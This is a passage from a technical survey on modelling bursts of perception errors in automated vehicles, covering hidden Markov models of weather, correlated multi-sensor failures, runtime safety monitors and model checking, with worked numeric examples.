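| Bursts of 5 seconds or more, per hour | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Chance of missing 10 given frames | 0.0039 | 0.0075 |
| Chance of missing 50 given frames | 0.00006 | 0.0049 |

The chain predicts five times too many one-second bursts and only about a ninth of the five-second ones. Its probability of missing 50 given frames is too low by a factor of more than 80. A simple check is to plot the share of bursts that last at least k frames on a logarithmic scale. Geometric bursts give a straight line, and a mixture gives a curve that flattens to the right. Engineers should be slow to discard the few long bursts as outliers, since three bursts account for over 80% of the misses here.

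A semi-Markov model repairs this. When a burst begins, the model draws its length L from whatever distribution fits the data, and when the burst ends, it draws the length of the gap before the next one in the same way. A burst of L frames contains L − k + 1 runs of k frames if L is at least k, and none otherwise. Averaging over bursts gives:

P(k misses in a row) = x · E[max(L − k + 1, 0)] / E[L]

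where E stands for the average. For geometric bursts, this reduces to x·λᵏ⁻¹.

In *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017) model LiDAR and radar errors by giving each position in a burst its own probability of continuing, so the chance that a second error follows the first can differ from the chance that a third follows the second. Multiplying the rate at which bursts begin by the first j − 1 of these probabilities gives the rate of bursts with at least j errors in a row. If the probabilities are all equal, the model is the two-state chain. They argue that engineers should care about the rates for two, three or more errors, because driver-assistance functions act only on information that stays consistent over several measurement cycles. These rates are also the hardest to measure, because there are fewer examples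 of longer bursts.

Their scheme separates two time scales. The continuation probabilities account for causes that last seconds, such as low sun or an object that reflects poorly. Weather that lasts minutes or hours changes the overall error rate, which they average across kinds of weather, weighted by the share of driving time spent in each. The division is convenient, but a fog bank that the car crosses in 22 seconds falls between the two scales. If all three blind spells in the labelled hour came from the same fog, a model with fog as a hidden state would fit better than one with a more flexible distribution of burst lengths.

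### Bursts inside the driving loop

The length of a burst matters because the car keeps moving during it. Engineers can study the effect in a simulator without simulating cameras and LiDAR. A perception error model takes the simulator's list of true object positions, removes or shifts some of the objects as the real system would, and passes the altered list to the planning software.

In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) developed such models because simulating sensor signals in detail takes a lot of computing and is still not realistic enough. They built the models from data, using the open-source driving software Apollo and nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, and ran them in a simulator called SVL. They compared a camera, a LiDAR and a combination of the two in three urban scenarios. The tests exposed limitations in the usual accuracy metrics, which score how well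 detections match the true objects but ignore time and the driving situation. Piazzoni and colleagues contrast a vehicle whose detection flickers on and off with one that the system loses less often but for longer, and suggest that long gaps may be slightly more of a safety concern. The two-state chain supports a stronger statement, because with x fixed at 0.01, raising λ from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the monitor ten times as likely to miss all of the example car's five frames.

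Some perception error models have no memory of this kind. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022) studied a camera system that detects other aircraft so that a plane can avoid them. It ran the detector on 10,000 images taken at positions spread evenly over the possible situations, then trained a small neural network to predict the probability of detection in each situation. The model drew each detection independently with that probability. Misses still cluster a little in such a model, because an aircraft that is hard to see at one moment is usually hard to see at the next. But because the images were unrelated, they can't show whether the detector's misses are independent in a given situation or persist from one moment to the next. If a detector misses half of all aircraft at a certain distance, the chance of ten misses in a row is 0.1% when the misses are independent, but 50%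 when it always misses the same half, such as white aircraft against cloud.

Piazzoni and colleagues also review models that include time, such as hidden Markov models and recurrent neural networks, which carry information from one frame to the next. They cite Innes and Ramamoorthy, who argue that a simulation of emergency braking need not look realistic as long as the planner receives errors with the same distribution as the real ones. That is reasonable only if the distribution covers how long errors last as well as how often they occur.

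Samal, Walton and colleagues (2023), in *A Markovian Error Model for False Negatives in DNN-based Perception-Driven Control Systems*, tested whether the temporal dependence of errors matters for control. They reasoned that a burst of errors effectively lowers the rate at which the controller can update its commands. They injected errors into a drone-control simulator, either independently or from a Markov model, and the Markov model gave the better estimate of control performance. A simulated drone is only indirect evidence about cars, but the mechanism is the same. Suppose a detector misses 20% of frames at ten frames per second. The controller receives eight updates a second on average, whatever the value of λ. But it goes half a second or more without an update about nine times an hour if misses are independent, and about 590 times an hour if λ is 0.8.

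In *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived a condition under which a car stays under control however long it drives, whereas simulation covers only the runs that engineers tried. Their model tracks the car's deviation from its target, such as the error in its distance to the vehicle ahead. The perception system switches between modes according to a continuous-time Markov chain, which uses rates per second instead of the earlier chain's probabilities per frame. The simplest case has two modes, one with a measurement and one without. Each measurement also contains random noise.

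Let Aᵢ be the matrix that describes how the deviation changes in mode i when the controller is active, and let qᵢⱼ be the rate of switching from mode i to mode j, with qᵢᵢ equal to minus the total rate of leaving mode i. The average squared deviation stays bounded if there are positive definite matrices Pᵢ, one for each mode, such that for every i:

AᵢᵀPᵢ + PᵢAᵢ + Σⱼ qᵢⱼPⱼ < 0

The matrices Pᵢ give a deviation more weight in modes where it is likely to grow. The condition requires the weighted deviation to shrink on average, whichever mode the system is in, apart from the effect of the noise.

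The meaning is easier to see with a single number as the deviation. Suppose it shrinks at rate α while the system detects the vehicle ahead and grows at rate β during a miss. Bursts start at rate s and end at rate d. The condition then reduces to:

βs < α(d − 2β)

With x = 0.01 and one-second bursts, s is about 0.01 per second and d is 1 per second. If α is 0.5 per second and β is 0.2 per second, the left side of the condition is 0.002 and the right side is 0.3, so the loop is stable by a wide margin. If β is instead 0.5 per second, the right side is zero and the condition fails for every positive s, however rare the misses are. Halving the average burst length would then make the loop stable again, but halving the frequency of bursts would not.

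This happens because, at β = 0.5, the squared deviation grows so quickly during a miss that rare, very long bursts make its average infinite. This is partly a product of the model, which allows bursts of any length and lets the deviation grow without limit, whereas a real car would soon crash or stop. Even so, the result is a reason not to judge a perception system by its miss rate alone.

Yan and colleagues also give a method for designing the controller and apply it to adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. Their controller uses different settings in different modes, so it has to detect when a detection is missing. It can do this when it loses a vehicle it was already tracking, but it cannot distinguish a vehicle it never detected from an empty lane. The Markov chain in their model also switches independently of the car's motion, even though misses affect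 that motion.

### Several sensors that fail together

A second sensor shortens bursts only if it still works while the first one fails. The earlier formula for the correlation between neighbouring frames also applies to two sensors in the same measurement cycle. If p is the probability that a sensor errs in a cycle, and c is the probability that one sensor errs given that the other does, the correlation ρ is (c − p)/(1 − p). When p is very small, ρ is close to c unless the errors are nearly independent.

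Berk and colleagues used this to examine three identical LiDAR or radar sensors that vote, so the system errs only if at least two sensors err. Each sensor makes a safety-relevant error once in 10⁷ hours and measures every 0.05 seconds. If the sensors are independent, the system's error rate is 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ per hour. With a correlation of only 10⁻⁵, the rate is about 3 × 10⁻¹² per hour, roughly seven million times higher. With full dependence, it is 10⁻⁷ per hour, the same as for one sensor.

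Even a small correlation ρ can greatly raise the system's error probability. When p and ρ are small, each of the three pairs of sensors errs together with a probability of about p(p + ρ), so the system's error probability per cycle is about 3p(p + ρ). Independence is a good approximation only if ρ is much smaller than p, which here is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹². Two real sensors on the same car are unlikely to have so small a correlation, since rain and poorly reflecting objects affect both.

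Correlation between sensor errors also determines how much testing the system needs. Berk and colleagues set a target of at most one system error in 10⁷ hours, with 95% probability, and calculated how many hours each sensor must be driven without an error to show that the system meets it. If the sensors are independent, 40 hours are enough, because each sensor may then make an error as often as once in 20 hours. With a correlation of at most 10⁻⁴, the test takes up to 5,900 hours. If the sensors are fully dependent, it takes 19.2 million hours.

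These short tests are valid only if the correlation really is that low, and Berk and colleagues expect that showing this will take more testing. We estimate that it would take about 19 million hours. At a correlation of 10⁻⁴, the target allows each sensor about one error in 3,000 hours, so the three sensors together produce an error about every 1,000 hours. To support a correlation below 10⁻⁴ by the same statistical rule, engineers would need about 19,000 errors with no two coinciding. This much testing cancels the time saved by the short tests, because the voting system fails when errors coincide. Engineers can avoid it only by estimating the correlation from more frequent events, such as minor errors or errors in deliberately bad conditions, and assuming that serious errors have the same correlation.

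The voting calculation covers one cycle at a time. Bock, Siegl and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability and test effort analysis of multi-sensor driver assistance systems*, modelled dependence both between successive errors and between sensors, mainly using discrete-time Markov chains. Their method gives an upper bound on the testing needed and lets engineers design a set of sensors to meet a given overall error probability. Anyone who uses the formulas should consult the corrigendum (Bock, Siegl and colleagues, 2021). Qiu, Bazan and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability assessment of multi-sensor perception system in automated driving functions*, extended the chain to three correlated sensors covering the same area, and also modelled misses and false alarms in different fields of view.

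In a general chain of this kind, a state records which sensors are in error. Two sensors give four states and three give eight, and a chain with eight states has 56 free transition probabilities. If the sensors are interchangeable, the state needs to record only how many are in error, which reduces the 56 probabilities to 12. Many of these transitions rarely appear in any dataset, such as one sensor recovering while two others stay in error.

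Suppose two sensors each have x = 0.01 and λ = 0.9, so that each misses a given run of ten frames with a probability of about 0.004. If their bursts are independent, both miss the same ten frames with a probability of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. If instead one burst in twenty has a common cause, such as heavy spray, and blinds both sensors for its whole length, the probability rises to about 2 × 10⁻⁴, some 14 times as high. Nearly all of it comes from the shared bursts, so making either sensor's own bursts rarer would barely help.

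Public datasets allow rough estimates of these quantities. Qiu, Kryda and colleagues (2021), in *Parameter tuning for a Markov-based multi-sensor system*, measured the dependence between successive errors and between sensors on KITTI, a set of recorded drives, and used the results in the Markov model for a hypothetical system with a stereo camera and a LiDAR. Qiu, Antesberger and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the impact of scenario and distance information on the reliability assessment*, did the same for the front camera and roof LiDAR in nuScenes, and accounted for rain, night and the distance of objects.

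Separating the conditions matters because weather can link the misses of two sensors, just as fog links those in successive frames. Suppose it rains 10% of the time, each of two sensors misses 5% of frames in rain and 0.5% otherwise, and their misses are independent within each kind of weather. Over all frames, each sensor misses 0.95%, but when one misses, the other misses with a probability of 2.9%, about three times its overall rate. A chain fitted to the pooled data would include this dependence in all weather, so it would overestimate the risk of misses in dry weather and underestimate it in rain.

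## Hidden-state models of road and weather conditions

Engineers who know the weather in every frame can fit a separate chain for each kind of weather. The car often lacks this information. Its camera image may be blurred or its rain sensor may detect drops, but neither signal is reliable, and no sensor directly measures whether the monitor is in a condition where it tends to fail.

A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a Markov chain whose state we can only infer from noisy observations. Here the hidden state is the operating condition. It persists from frame to frame and sets the probability of each observation, such as a blur flag while the car is driving or a missed detection in labelled test data.

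### A condition that persists

An HMM consists of a list of conditions and three sets of probabilities: that a drive starts in each condition, that one condition gives way to another in the next frame, and that each condition produces each possible observation. The probability of a sequence of conditions c₁, c₂, … together with a sequence of observations z₁, z₂, … is a product:

start(c₁) · obs(z₁ | c₁) · move(c₁ → c₂) · obs(z₂ | c₂) · move(c₂ → c₃) · …

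Each observation depends only on the condition in its own frame. Any link between frames therefore comes from the condition.

Suppose the example car meets two conditions, clear and adverse. Adverse conditions take up 1% of frames and last 1,000 frames on average, which is 100 seconds. They therefore end in any given frame with probability 0.001. Since they must begin as often as they end, a clear frame turns adverse with probability 0.001 × 0.01/0.99, or about 10⁻⁵, and a clear spell lasts 2.75 hours on average. The monitor misses 0.1% of frames in clear conditions and 20% in adverse ones. Its overall miss rate is:

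x = 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.00299

Two thirds of the misses fall in the 1% of frames with adverse conditions, where the monitor misses with probability 0.2 per frame. Five misses in a row occur almost only in these conditions, with probability 0.01 × 0.2⁵, or about 3.2 × 10⁻⁶. Clear conditions add only about 10⁻¹⁵ to this probability.

To compare this with the two-state chain, we need the persistence λ that engineers would measure on the same drives. The probability that the monitor misses both of two neighbouring frames is about 0.0004, and dividing this by x gives λ = 0.134.

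| Misses in a row | Independent frames | Two-state chain | HMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10⁻¹³ | 9.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10 | 5.7 × 10⁻²⁶ | 4.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ |

The chain's estimate is far better than one that assumes independence, but it is still too low, by a factor of 3 for five misses in a row and 24 for ten. The chain multiplies the probability by 0.134 for each further miss, which is an average over clear and adverse frames. After two misses in a row, however, the car is almost certainly in adverse conditions, where the factor should be 0.2.

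In the chain, the chance of another miss also falls too quickly. One second after a miss, it is back to the usual 0.3%. In the HMM it is still 13% after one second and 10% after 30 seconds. A car that fails to detect one stopped vehicle in fog is therefore much more likely than usual to miss the next one.

For conditions that change within the run, the general formula uses matrices. Let π be the row of long-run shares of the conditions, A the matrix of probabilities of moving between them, E a diagonal matrix of their miss rates and **1** a column of ones. Then:

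P(k misses in a row) = π E (A E)ᵏ⁻¹ **1**

These figures assume that hazards are equally common in both conditions. If the driving function causes hazards ten times as often in adverse frames, about 9% of all hazards occur in those frames, and the chance that the monitor misses five frames of a randomly chosen hazard rises to 2.9 × 10⁻⁵.

The HMM also assumes that misses within a condition are independent, which fails for a strange object that looks the same in every frame. Engineers can instead give each condition its own persistence. If the example monitor has a persistence of 0.6 in adverse conditions and the same 20% miss rate, the probability of five misses in a row is 2.6 × 10⁻⁴, about 80 times the earlier figure. Piazzoni and colleagues do something similar in their perception error model, which uses a separate Markov chain for each external condition to describe whether the system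 detects an object. They call it an HMM, but its hidden state is whether the system detects the object, not the weather, which the simulation sets.

A model with only two conditions describes weather crudely. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) allows either a separate error model for each condition, such as daylight and night, or a single model in which light intensity or fog density varies continuously. A continuous variable avoids an arbitrary line between thin and thick fog, but engineers must estimate how the error rate changes over the variable's whole range.

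### Inferring the condition while driving

The car can estimate road and weather conditions with a forward filter, which keeps a running probability, called the belief, that conditions are adverse. Suppose a blur flag appears in 70% of adverse frames and 5% of clear ones. The filter takes three steps in each new frame.

1. It allows for a change of condition since the last frame. If the belief was b, it becomes b′ = 0.999 b + 0.00001 (1 − b).
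2. It weighs the new observation. If the flag is on, the belief becomes 0.7 b′ / (0.7 b′ + 0.05 (1 − b′)). If the flag is off, the filter uses 0.3 and 0.95 in place of 0.7 and 0.05.
3. It converts the belief into an expected miss rate, 0.2 b + 0.001 (1 − b).

At the start of a drive, the belief that conditions are adverse is 1%, the long-run share of adverse frames. The table shows how this belief changes over three frames with the flag on and one with the flag off.

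| Frame | Flag | Belief that conditions are adverse | Expected miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none yet | 1% | 0.3% |
| 1 | on | 12% | 2.6% |
| 2 | on | 66% | 13% |
| 3 | on | 97% | 19% |
| 4 | off | 89% | 18% |

A single flag leaves the filter's estimated probability of adverse conditions low because such conditions are rare. Each flag multiplies the odds of adverse conditions by 14 (0.7/0.05), and each frame without a flag divides them by about 3. After a long stretch without flags, the probability falls to about five in a million, and it then takes five flags in a row to raise it above 50%.

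The full belief over conditions matters, even when one condition is clearly the more likely. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, consider an earlier monitoring method too imprecise because it selects only the most likely hidden state. In the example, such a monitor would still assume clear conditions after the first flag and expect a miss rate of 0.1% instead of the correct 2.6%.

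### Flags that repeat

The filter treats each flag as independent evidence, but real flags are correlated. For example, a smear on the lens or a low sun behind a row of trees can trigger the blur flag for many consecutive frames in otherwise clear conditions.

Suppose that flags in clear conditions still cover 5% of frames but have a persistence of 0.9, so they come in bursts of ten frames on average. An hour of clear driving then has about 118 bursts of five frames or more, each of which raises the belief above 50%. If the flags were independent, five in a row would occur about once in 94 hours. A car that slowed down whenever the belief passed 50% would slow down unnecessarily about twice a minute.

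Including the previous flag in the model fixes this, because a repeated flag then counts only for the evidence it adds. If one flag follows another with probability 0.95 in adverse conditions and 0.9 in clear ones, a second flag in a row multiplies the odds of adverse conditions by 0.95/0.9, or about 1.06, instead of 14. Three flags at the start of a drive then raise the estimated probability of adverse conditions to 14% instead of 97%, and most of the evidence comes from the first flag.

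The corrected filter is slower to recognise real fog. A second signal helps only if its errors have different causes from those of the first. A blur flag and a rain flag computed from the same wet lens will tend to appear together, and the filter will again count one event twice. An outside temperature reading or a weather report is weaker evidence about any single frame, but it adds more to a blur flag than another camera signal does.

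### Monitors derived from hidden-state models

The filter becomes a safety monitor once engineers assign a risk to each hidden state, such as the probability of a crash within the next three seconds. The monitor averages these risks, weighting each by the belief in that state, and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. The hidden state can include other vehicles' positions as well as weather. Three lines of work give such monitors guarantees, each under different assumptions about what engineers know.

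*Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) covers systems in which some behaviour has no known probability. Its example is a plane landing while a maintenance vehicle may cross the runway. Suppose the vehicle is equally likely to have stayed at the side or moved to the middle. The plane's perception system reports "middle" with probability 3/4 if the vehicle is there and 1/3 if it is not. After one such report, the probability that the vehicle is in the middle is 9/13, or 69%.

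That calculation requires a probability that the vehicle moves, but engineers may be unable to estimate one for a driver's decision. A Markov decision process is a Markov chain in which some steps depend on a choice instead of chance. Junges and colleagues use choices to represent the vehicle's behaviour, although choices can also represent the car's own actions. Their monitor calculates the risk under whichever choices make it highest given the observations. The estimate is never too low if the model includes everything the vehicle might do and the model's other probabilities are right.

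This caution requires a lot of computation, because the filter has to track one belief for each way the choices could have gone. Junges and colleagues show that the filter can discard beliefs that are averages of others, since the highest risk always occurs at an extreme belief. But they also construct models with 2n + 1 states in which 2ⁿ extreme beliefs remain, which is about a million beliefs for 41 states. Rounding small probabilities down to zero can cause unlimited error. If the filter drops a state that it considers unlikely, a later observation that only this state can explain appears impossible.

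Their alternative is to unroll the model. The monitor makes a copy of the model for each observation so far, sends every path that contradicts the observations back to the start, and computes the highest probability of ending in a dangerous state. Computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the model and the number of observations, but memory use keeps growing during the drive.

Junges and colleagues ran 50 random sequences on each model and stopped a sequence if any single update took more than a second. On an airport model with 20,910 states, the filter finished all 50 sequences, taking about 0.01 seconds per observation. It finished none on a model of similar size whose sensor switched at random between two states, much as the example car's camera does between clear and adverse conditions. It also failed on 49 sequences of a robot-avoidance model with only 2,161 states, so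 the number of states does not reliably predict difficulty.

Unrolling processed 100 observations in all 50 sequences for each of these models. On the largest airport model, with 41,820 states, the hundredth observation took an average of 0.14 seconds, longer than the 0.1 seconds per frame available to the example car. Only 11 sequences reached 500 observations, which is 50 seconds of driving at that frame rate. A faster approximate solver reached 500 observations in all 50 sequences on that airport model, but on the robot-avoidance model it finished only 36 of 50 at 100 observations. Junges and colleagues note that such solvers have numerical trouble with unlikely observation sequences, which is worrying because dangerous situations may well produce them.

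A monitor that computes probabilities on board is harder to verify than simple code. When engineers know the whole model, they can do most of the computing in advance, as in *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (van der Maas and Junges, 2025). The resulting monitor is a finite automaton, a fixed table that gives the next internal state for each current state and observation and marks the states that raise an alarm.

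Their toy example is a car that is on a dry road, on ice or off the road, with a sensor that reports "icy" both on ice and off the road. From a dry road, the car moves onto ice with probability 0.9 and off the road with probability 0.1. From ice, it stays on ice with probability 0.25, slides off the road with probability 0.25 and returns to a dry road with probability 0.5. Once off the road, it stays off. If the sensor reports dry, icy, icy, there are three possible histories: dry, ice, ice; dry, ice, off-road; and dry, off-road, off-road.

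| History after the dry stretch | Probability |
|---|---|
| Ice, then ice | 0.9 × 1/4 = 9/40 |
| Ice, then off the road | 0.9 × 1/4 = 9/40 |
| Off the road both times | 0.1 = 4/40 |

The car is off the road in outcomes with probability 13/40, out of a total of 22/40, so the risk is 13/22, or 59%. After only one icy reading, the risk is 10%. With a threshold of 25% and sequences of up to three readings, the correct monitor raises an alarm after two icy readings in a row, and it can do this without calculating the risk while the car is driving.

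A monitor is correct in this sense if, for all observation sequences up to a fixed length, it raises an alarm when the risk exceeds the threshold and does not when the risk is below it. Correctness depends on the observations and the threshold. In the toy example, the correct monitor raises no alarm after one icy reading, although one in ten cars with that reading is off the road.

Van der Maas and Junges prove that checking correctness is coNP-complete, so every known method can take exponential time in the worst case. Their checker uses a tool for probabilistic models to search for a misclassified sequence, and it runs inside a learning loop. The learner proposes an automaton, the checker returns a sequence that the automaton misclassifies, and the learner revises the automaton until the checker finds no such sequence.

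For comparison, a version of the learner tested the automaton only on random samples of up to 100,000 sequences. In 6 of 38 benchmarks, it produced a monitor that missed alarms. Random samples are unlikely to include a dangerous sequence if it is rare enough. For example, a sequence that occurs once in a million has about a 10% chance of appearing in 100,000 samples.

The verified monitors covered up to 10²² possible sequences of readings, but the sequences were short. Checking one monitor for the icy-road model, which has three states, took under a second for 10 readings and about 21 minutes for 25. At ten frames per second, 25 readings cover 2.5 seconds, which is too short to exploit a fog bank that lasts 100 seconds unless each reading summarises many frames. Letting the monitor either raise an alarm or stay silent in a grey zone between two thresholds made the monitors two to five times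 smaller and sped up learning on several benchmarks.

Both of these approaches take the model's probabilities as given. When engineers know the probabilities only within ranges, they can use an interval HMM, which replaces each probability of moving between conditions with a lower and an upper bound. The monitor of Skurka and colleagues computes the risk for the worst set of probabilities within these bounds. They prove that its estimate is at least as high as that of an ideal monitor that knows the true probabilities, as long as those probabilities lie within the bounds. They also prove that the estimate can be computed in polynomial time.

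For the example car, suppose engineers know only that a drive starts in adverse conditions with a probability between 0.2% and 5%. The estimated probability of adverse conditions is then between 3% and 42% after one flag, and between 28% and 91% after two. A cautious monitor acts on the upper figures, so it will raise more false alarms than an ideal monitor if the true starting probability is near 0.2%.

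To learn the intervals, Skurka and colleagues start with an almost complete range, from ε to 1 − ε, and narrow it by counting. If the data contain N frames in a condition and k of them end it, each bound I becomes:

(n · I + k) / (n + N)

The number n sets how much weight the old bounds carry against new data, and the method uses a smaller n if the data contradict the old interval. Suppose n = 10, ε = 0.0001, and engineers have recorded 1,000 adverse frames and seen one spell end. The interval for the probability that a spell ends is then 0.00099 to 0.0109, which corresponds to spells of about 90 to 1,010 frames.

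This interval is not a confidence interval. If spells lasted 2,000 frames on average, the chance of seeing exactly one end in 1,000 frames would still be about 30%, yet the interval excludes that length. Skurka and colleagues prove that the intervals converge on the true values as the data grow without limit. With finite data, the true values may lie outside the intervals, and the estimate is guaranteed to be cautious only if they lie inside. Engineers who need that guarantee should use wider intervals with a stated confidence level.

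Their tests used simulated landings, robots avoiding each other and a snakes-and-ladders game. The simulated systems were Markov models, so each monitor could be compared with the ideal one. The interval monitors missed fewer dangerous sequences than the ideal monitor at every threshold on all the benchmarks analysed in detail, except a version of the board game that hid some state variables from the learner. False alarms stayed close to the ideal rate.

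An ordinary HMM, with each probability estimated by its observed frequency, underestimated the risk for almost half of the sequences in one typical benchmark, though mostly by a small amount. The errors became large in a model that Skurka and colleagues built with some rarely visited states. The ordinary HMM had too few samples from those states and classed some high-risk sequences as low-risk, whereas the interval monitor kept wide probability ranges for those states and overestimated the risk.

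Skurka and colleagues also tested model-free monitors, which learn to predict risk directly from observations, without a model of the hidden states. They trained a regression and a neural method based on conformal prediction, a technique for attaching error bounds to predictions. Both were less accurate than the interval learner trained on the same number of samples. The researchers think the neural method did badly because it was designed for systems without randomness.

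| Monitor | Time to learn | Time per risk estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary HMM | 9 s | 1.8 ms |
| Interval HMM | 110 s | 20 ms |
| Regression | 10 s | 0.003 ms |
| Conformal prediction (on a graphics processor) | 345 s | 1.6 ms |

Twenty milliseconds would fit within the example car's frame time. But the comparison favours the model-based monitors, since the test systems were Markov models and the learner was given their states. On the two largest benchmarks, with 10,760 and 21,520 states, none of the methods learned a reasonable monitor. Skurka and colleagues suspect that dangerous sequences were too rare in these benchmarks and that learning stopped too early.

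A model-free monitor can prevent collisions in a closed loop and still raise too many alarms. In a bachelor's thesis, *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, Cluitmans (2025) trained decision trees to predict a collision with a parked car one second ahead, using half a second (five time steps) of distances, closing speeds and steering angles. An alarm made the simulated car brake. In the easier scenarios, the monitor prevented almost all collisions and its alarm rate was stable. When the car had to pull out from behind the parked car, collisions stayed rare, but in some training rounds the monitor raised an alarm in almost every run. Cluitmans attributes this to overfitting. A different kind of classifier might do better, but no monitor limited to half a second of history could use a blur flag from ten seconds earlier, which a filter carries forward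 in its belief.

### Fitting the model and choosing the number of conditions

If engineers have labelled the condition in every frame, they can fit an HMM by counting, as for the two-state chain. Spells are much scarcer than frames, however. In the example, an adverse spell occurs about once every 2.8 hours, so 100 hours of driving contain 3.6 million frames but only about 36 adverse spells. The estimated average length of an adverse spell is then uncertain by about a third in either direction.

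Without labels, engineers usually use the Baum-Welch algorithm. It starts from a guess at the model's probabilities, runs a filter forwards and backwards through each recording to estimate how likely each condition was in each frame, recalculates the probabilities from those estimates, and repeats until they settle. Skurka and colleagues warn that methods based on this algorithm are highly sensitive to the starting guess. The conditions it finds may also be unrelated to weather. For example, if the monitor misses more in towns than on motorways, the two hidden states may represent town and motorway.

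Merging different conditions can hide most of the risk. Suppose the adverse frames are 80% fog, where the monitor misses 10% of frames, and 20% glare, where it misses 60%. The average miss rate is still 20%, so a model with a single adverse condition matches it. But the probability of five misses in a row is now 0.01 × (0.8 × 0.1⁵ + 0.2 × 0.6⁵), or 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, which is nearly 50 times the figure for the merged condition and comes almost entirely from glare.

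Each added condition brings more parameters to estimate. A model with K conditions, one flag and one miss rate per condition has K² + K free probabilities, which is 6 for two conditions and 30 for five. K is commonly chosen with an information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and subtracts a penalty for each parameter. Pohle, Langrock and colleagues (2017), in *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models*, show by simulation that such criteria tend to select too many states when each state should have a real-world meaning, and they propose a step-by-step procedure that leaves room for judgement. Their case study is muskox movement, but the same problem is likely in driving. An HMM assumes that the length of a spell follows a geometric distribution, but a tunnel takes about the same time on every trip, and an information criterion may add several states just to fit that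 nearly constant duration.

There may be no correct number of hidden states to find. *Penalized estimation in high-dimensional hidden Markov models with state-specific graphical models* (2012), which comes from genome research, notes that if the model's assumptions are wrong, selection is not generally guaranteed to recover the correct number. In its tests, selection stayed accurate when the data deviated mildly from the assumptions but became inaccurate when extreme values were common. The paper adds that the best number for prediction is still well defined as the one that gives the smallest expected error.

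Prediction is also the more useful standard for judging models of a safety monitor's failures. Engineers can fit models with two, three and four conditions to some drives and check how well each predicts the number of long runs of misses in others. They should not split a drive between the two sets, because frames from the same fog bank in both would make any model look good.

### Conditions that the data never contained

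*The missing link* divides the drives that contain a given hazardous situation into separate sets, one for each listed condition that affects perception and a nominal set for drives with none of these conditions. It then adds up the sets' contributions, each weighted by its probability. Drives with only unlisted conditions therefore count as nominal, and an unlisted condition that never occurred in testing is assigned the nominal miss rate. The paper recommends drawing up the list with a systematic method such as CV-HAZOP, a hazard analysis for computer vision, and acknowledges that the approach depends on how well the list covers the external causes of hazardous errors.

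An HMM has the same weakness, and its filter can make it worse. Suppose a new kind of reflective road surface makes the monitor miss everything without setting off the blur flag. After many frames without a flag, the filter's probability of adverse conditions falls to five in a million, and the expected miss rate drops to 0.1% while the actual rate is 100%.

Probability intervals protect against conditions that are rare in the data, because the intervals for those conditions stay wide, but only if the model has a state for them. Skurka and colleagues assume that engineers know the states and the possible transitions between them, and their convergence proof does not apply when the learner lacks some of the state variables. Plain counting assigns zero probability to any transition that never occurred in the data, such as glare straight after fog, so the filter can never infer that transition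 from later evidence. Setting the lower bound of each interval slightly above zero avoids this.

Engineers can also add a catch-all condition with a pessimistic miss rate. If they assume that unlisted conditions take up one frame in 100,000 and that the monitor always misses in them, the probability of five consecutive misses in the original example rises from 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. The catch-all condition then accounts for three quarters of the risk, but its assumed share is hard to check by test driving. If each spell lasts 100 seconds, a share of one frame in 100,000 amounts to one spell in about 2,800 hours. To rule out a larger share with 95% confidence, engineers would need about 8,300 hours of driving without such a spell, and they would have to be able to recognise one if it occurred.

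## Markov models that include the car's own control actions

When the car fails to detect a pedestrian, it does not slow down, so it reaches her sooner and has fewer images in which to correct the mistake. The models so far mostly leave out this effect because they describe when a monitor fails but not what the car does next. Engineers can include it by combining perception, control and motion in a single Markov chain whose state records the physical situation, such as the car's speed and its distance to the pedestrian.

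### One step of the joint chain

Each step of the chain covers one camera image or one decision, and has four parts.

1. The current state s is the true situation, for example a pedestrian 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h.
2. The model draws a perception result y, such as "pedestrian" or "nothing there", with a probability P(y | s) that depends on the state.
3. The controller chooses an action. It receives y but not the true situation, so after a miss it behaves as if the road were empty.
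4. The equations of motion turn the state and the action into the next state s′.

The probability of moving from s to s′ is the total probability of all the perception results that lead there:

P(s → s′) = Σ P(y | s), over every y for which the controller's action takes the car from s to s′

The neural network enters the chain only through P(y | s), which engineers can estimate from labelled images without analysing the network's inner workings.

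Modellers have to decide which perception results the Markov chain should distinguish. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* lists four kinds of error: missed objects, objects that do not exist, wrong classes, and wrong values for properties such as position. Only errors that change the car's action affect the chain. For example, if the car stops for a group of three pedestrians whether the network finds all three or only two, missing one does not affect the chain.

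Published error rates may not suit estimates of crash probability. In one benchmark that the same paper cites, a detection counts only if the predicted and true boxes share at least 70% of their combined area for a car, or 50% for a pedestrian. A pedestrian detection with 45% overlap therefore counts as a miss, although the planner might well brake for it. Engineers who want a crash probability should define a miss by how the planner responds.

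### Feedback alone can make failures dependent

Suppose a car approaches a pedestrian on a crossing. It gets one look from far away and misses her with probability 0.3. If it detects her, it slows down and gets four more looks at close range. If it misses her, it keeps its speed and gets only two. Each close look misses her with probability 0.2, regardless of earlier results. The car stops if any close look detects her and crashes otherwise.

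A model checker is a program that computes the probability that a chain satisfies a stated requirement, such as "the car never hits the pedestrian". It gives the crash state the value 1 and the stopped state the value 0. Every other state's value V is the average over the states that can follow it:

V(s) = Σ P(s → s′) · V(s′)

In this example the checker can work backwards from the last look. In larger chains, which may return to earlier states, it solves the equations together, usually by repeated approximation. If the model is a Markov decision process, the checker assumes the worst option wherever there is a choice.

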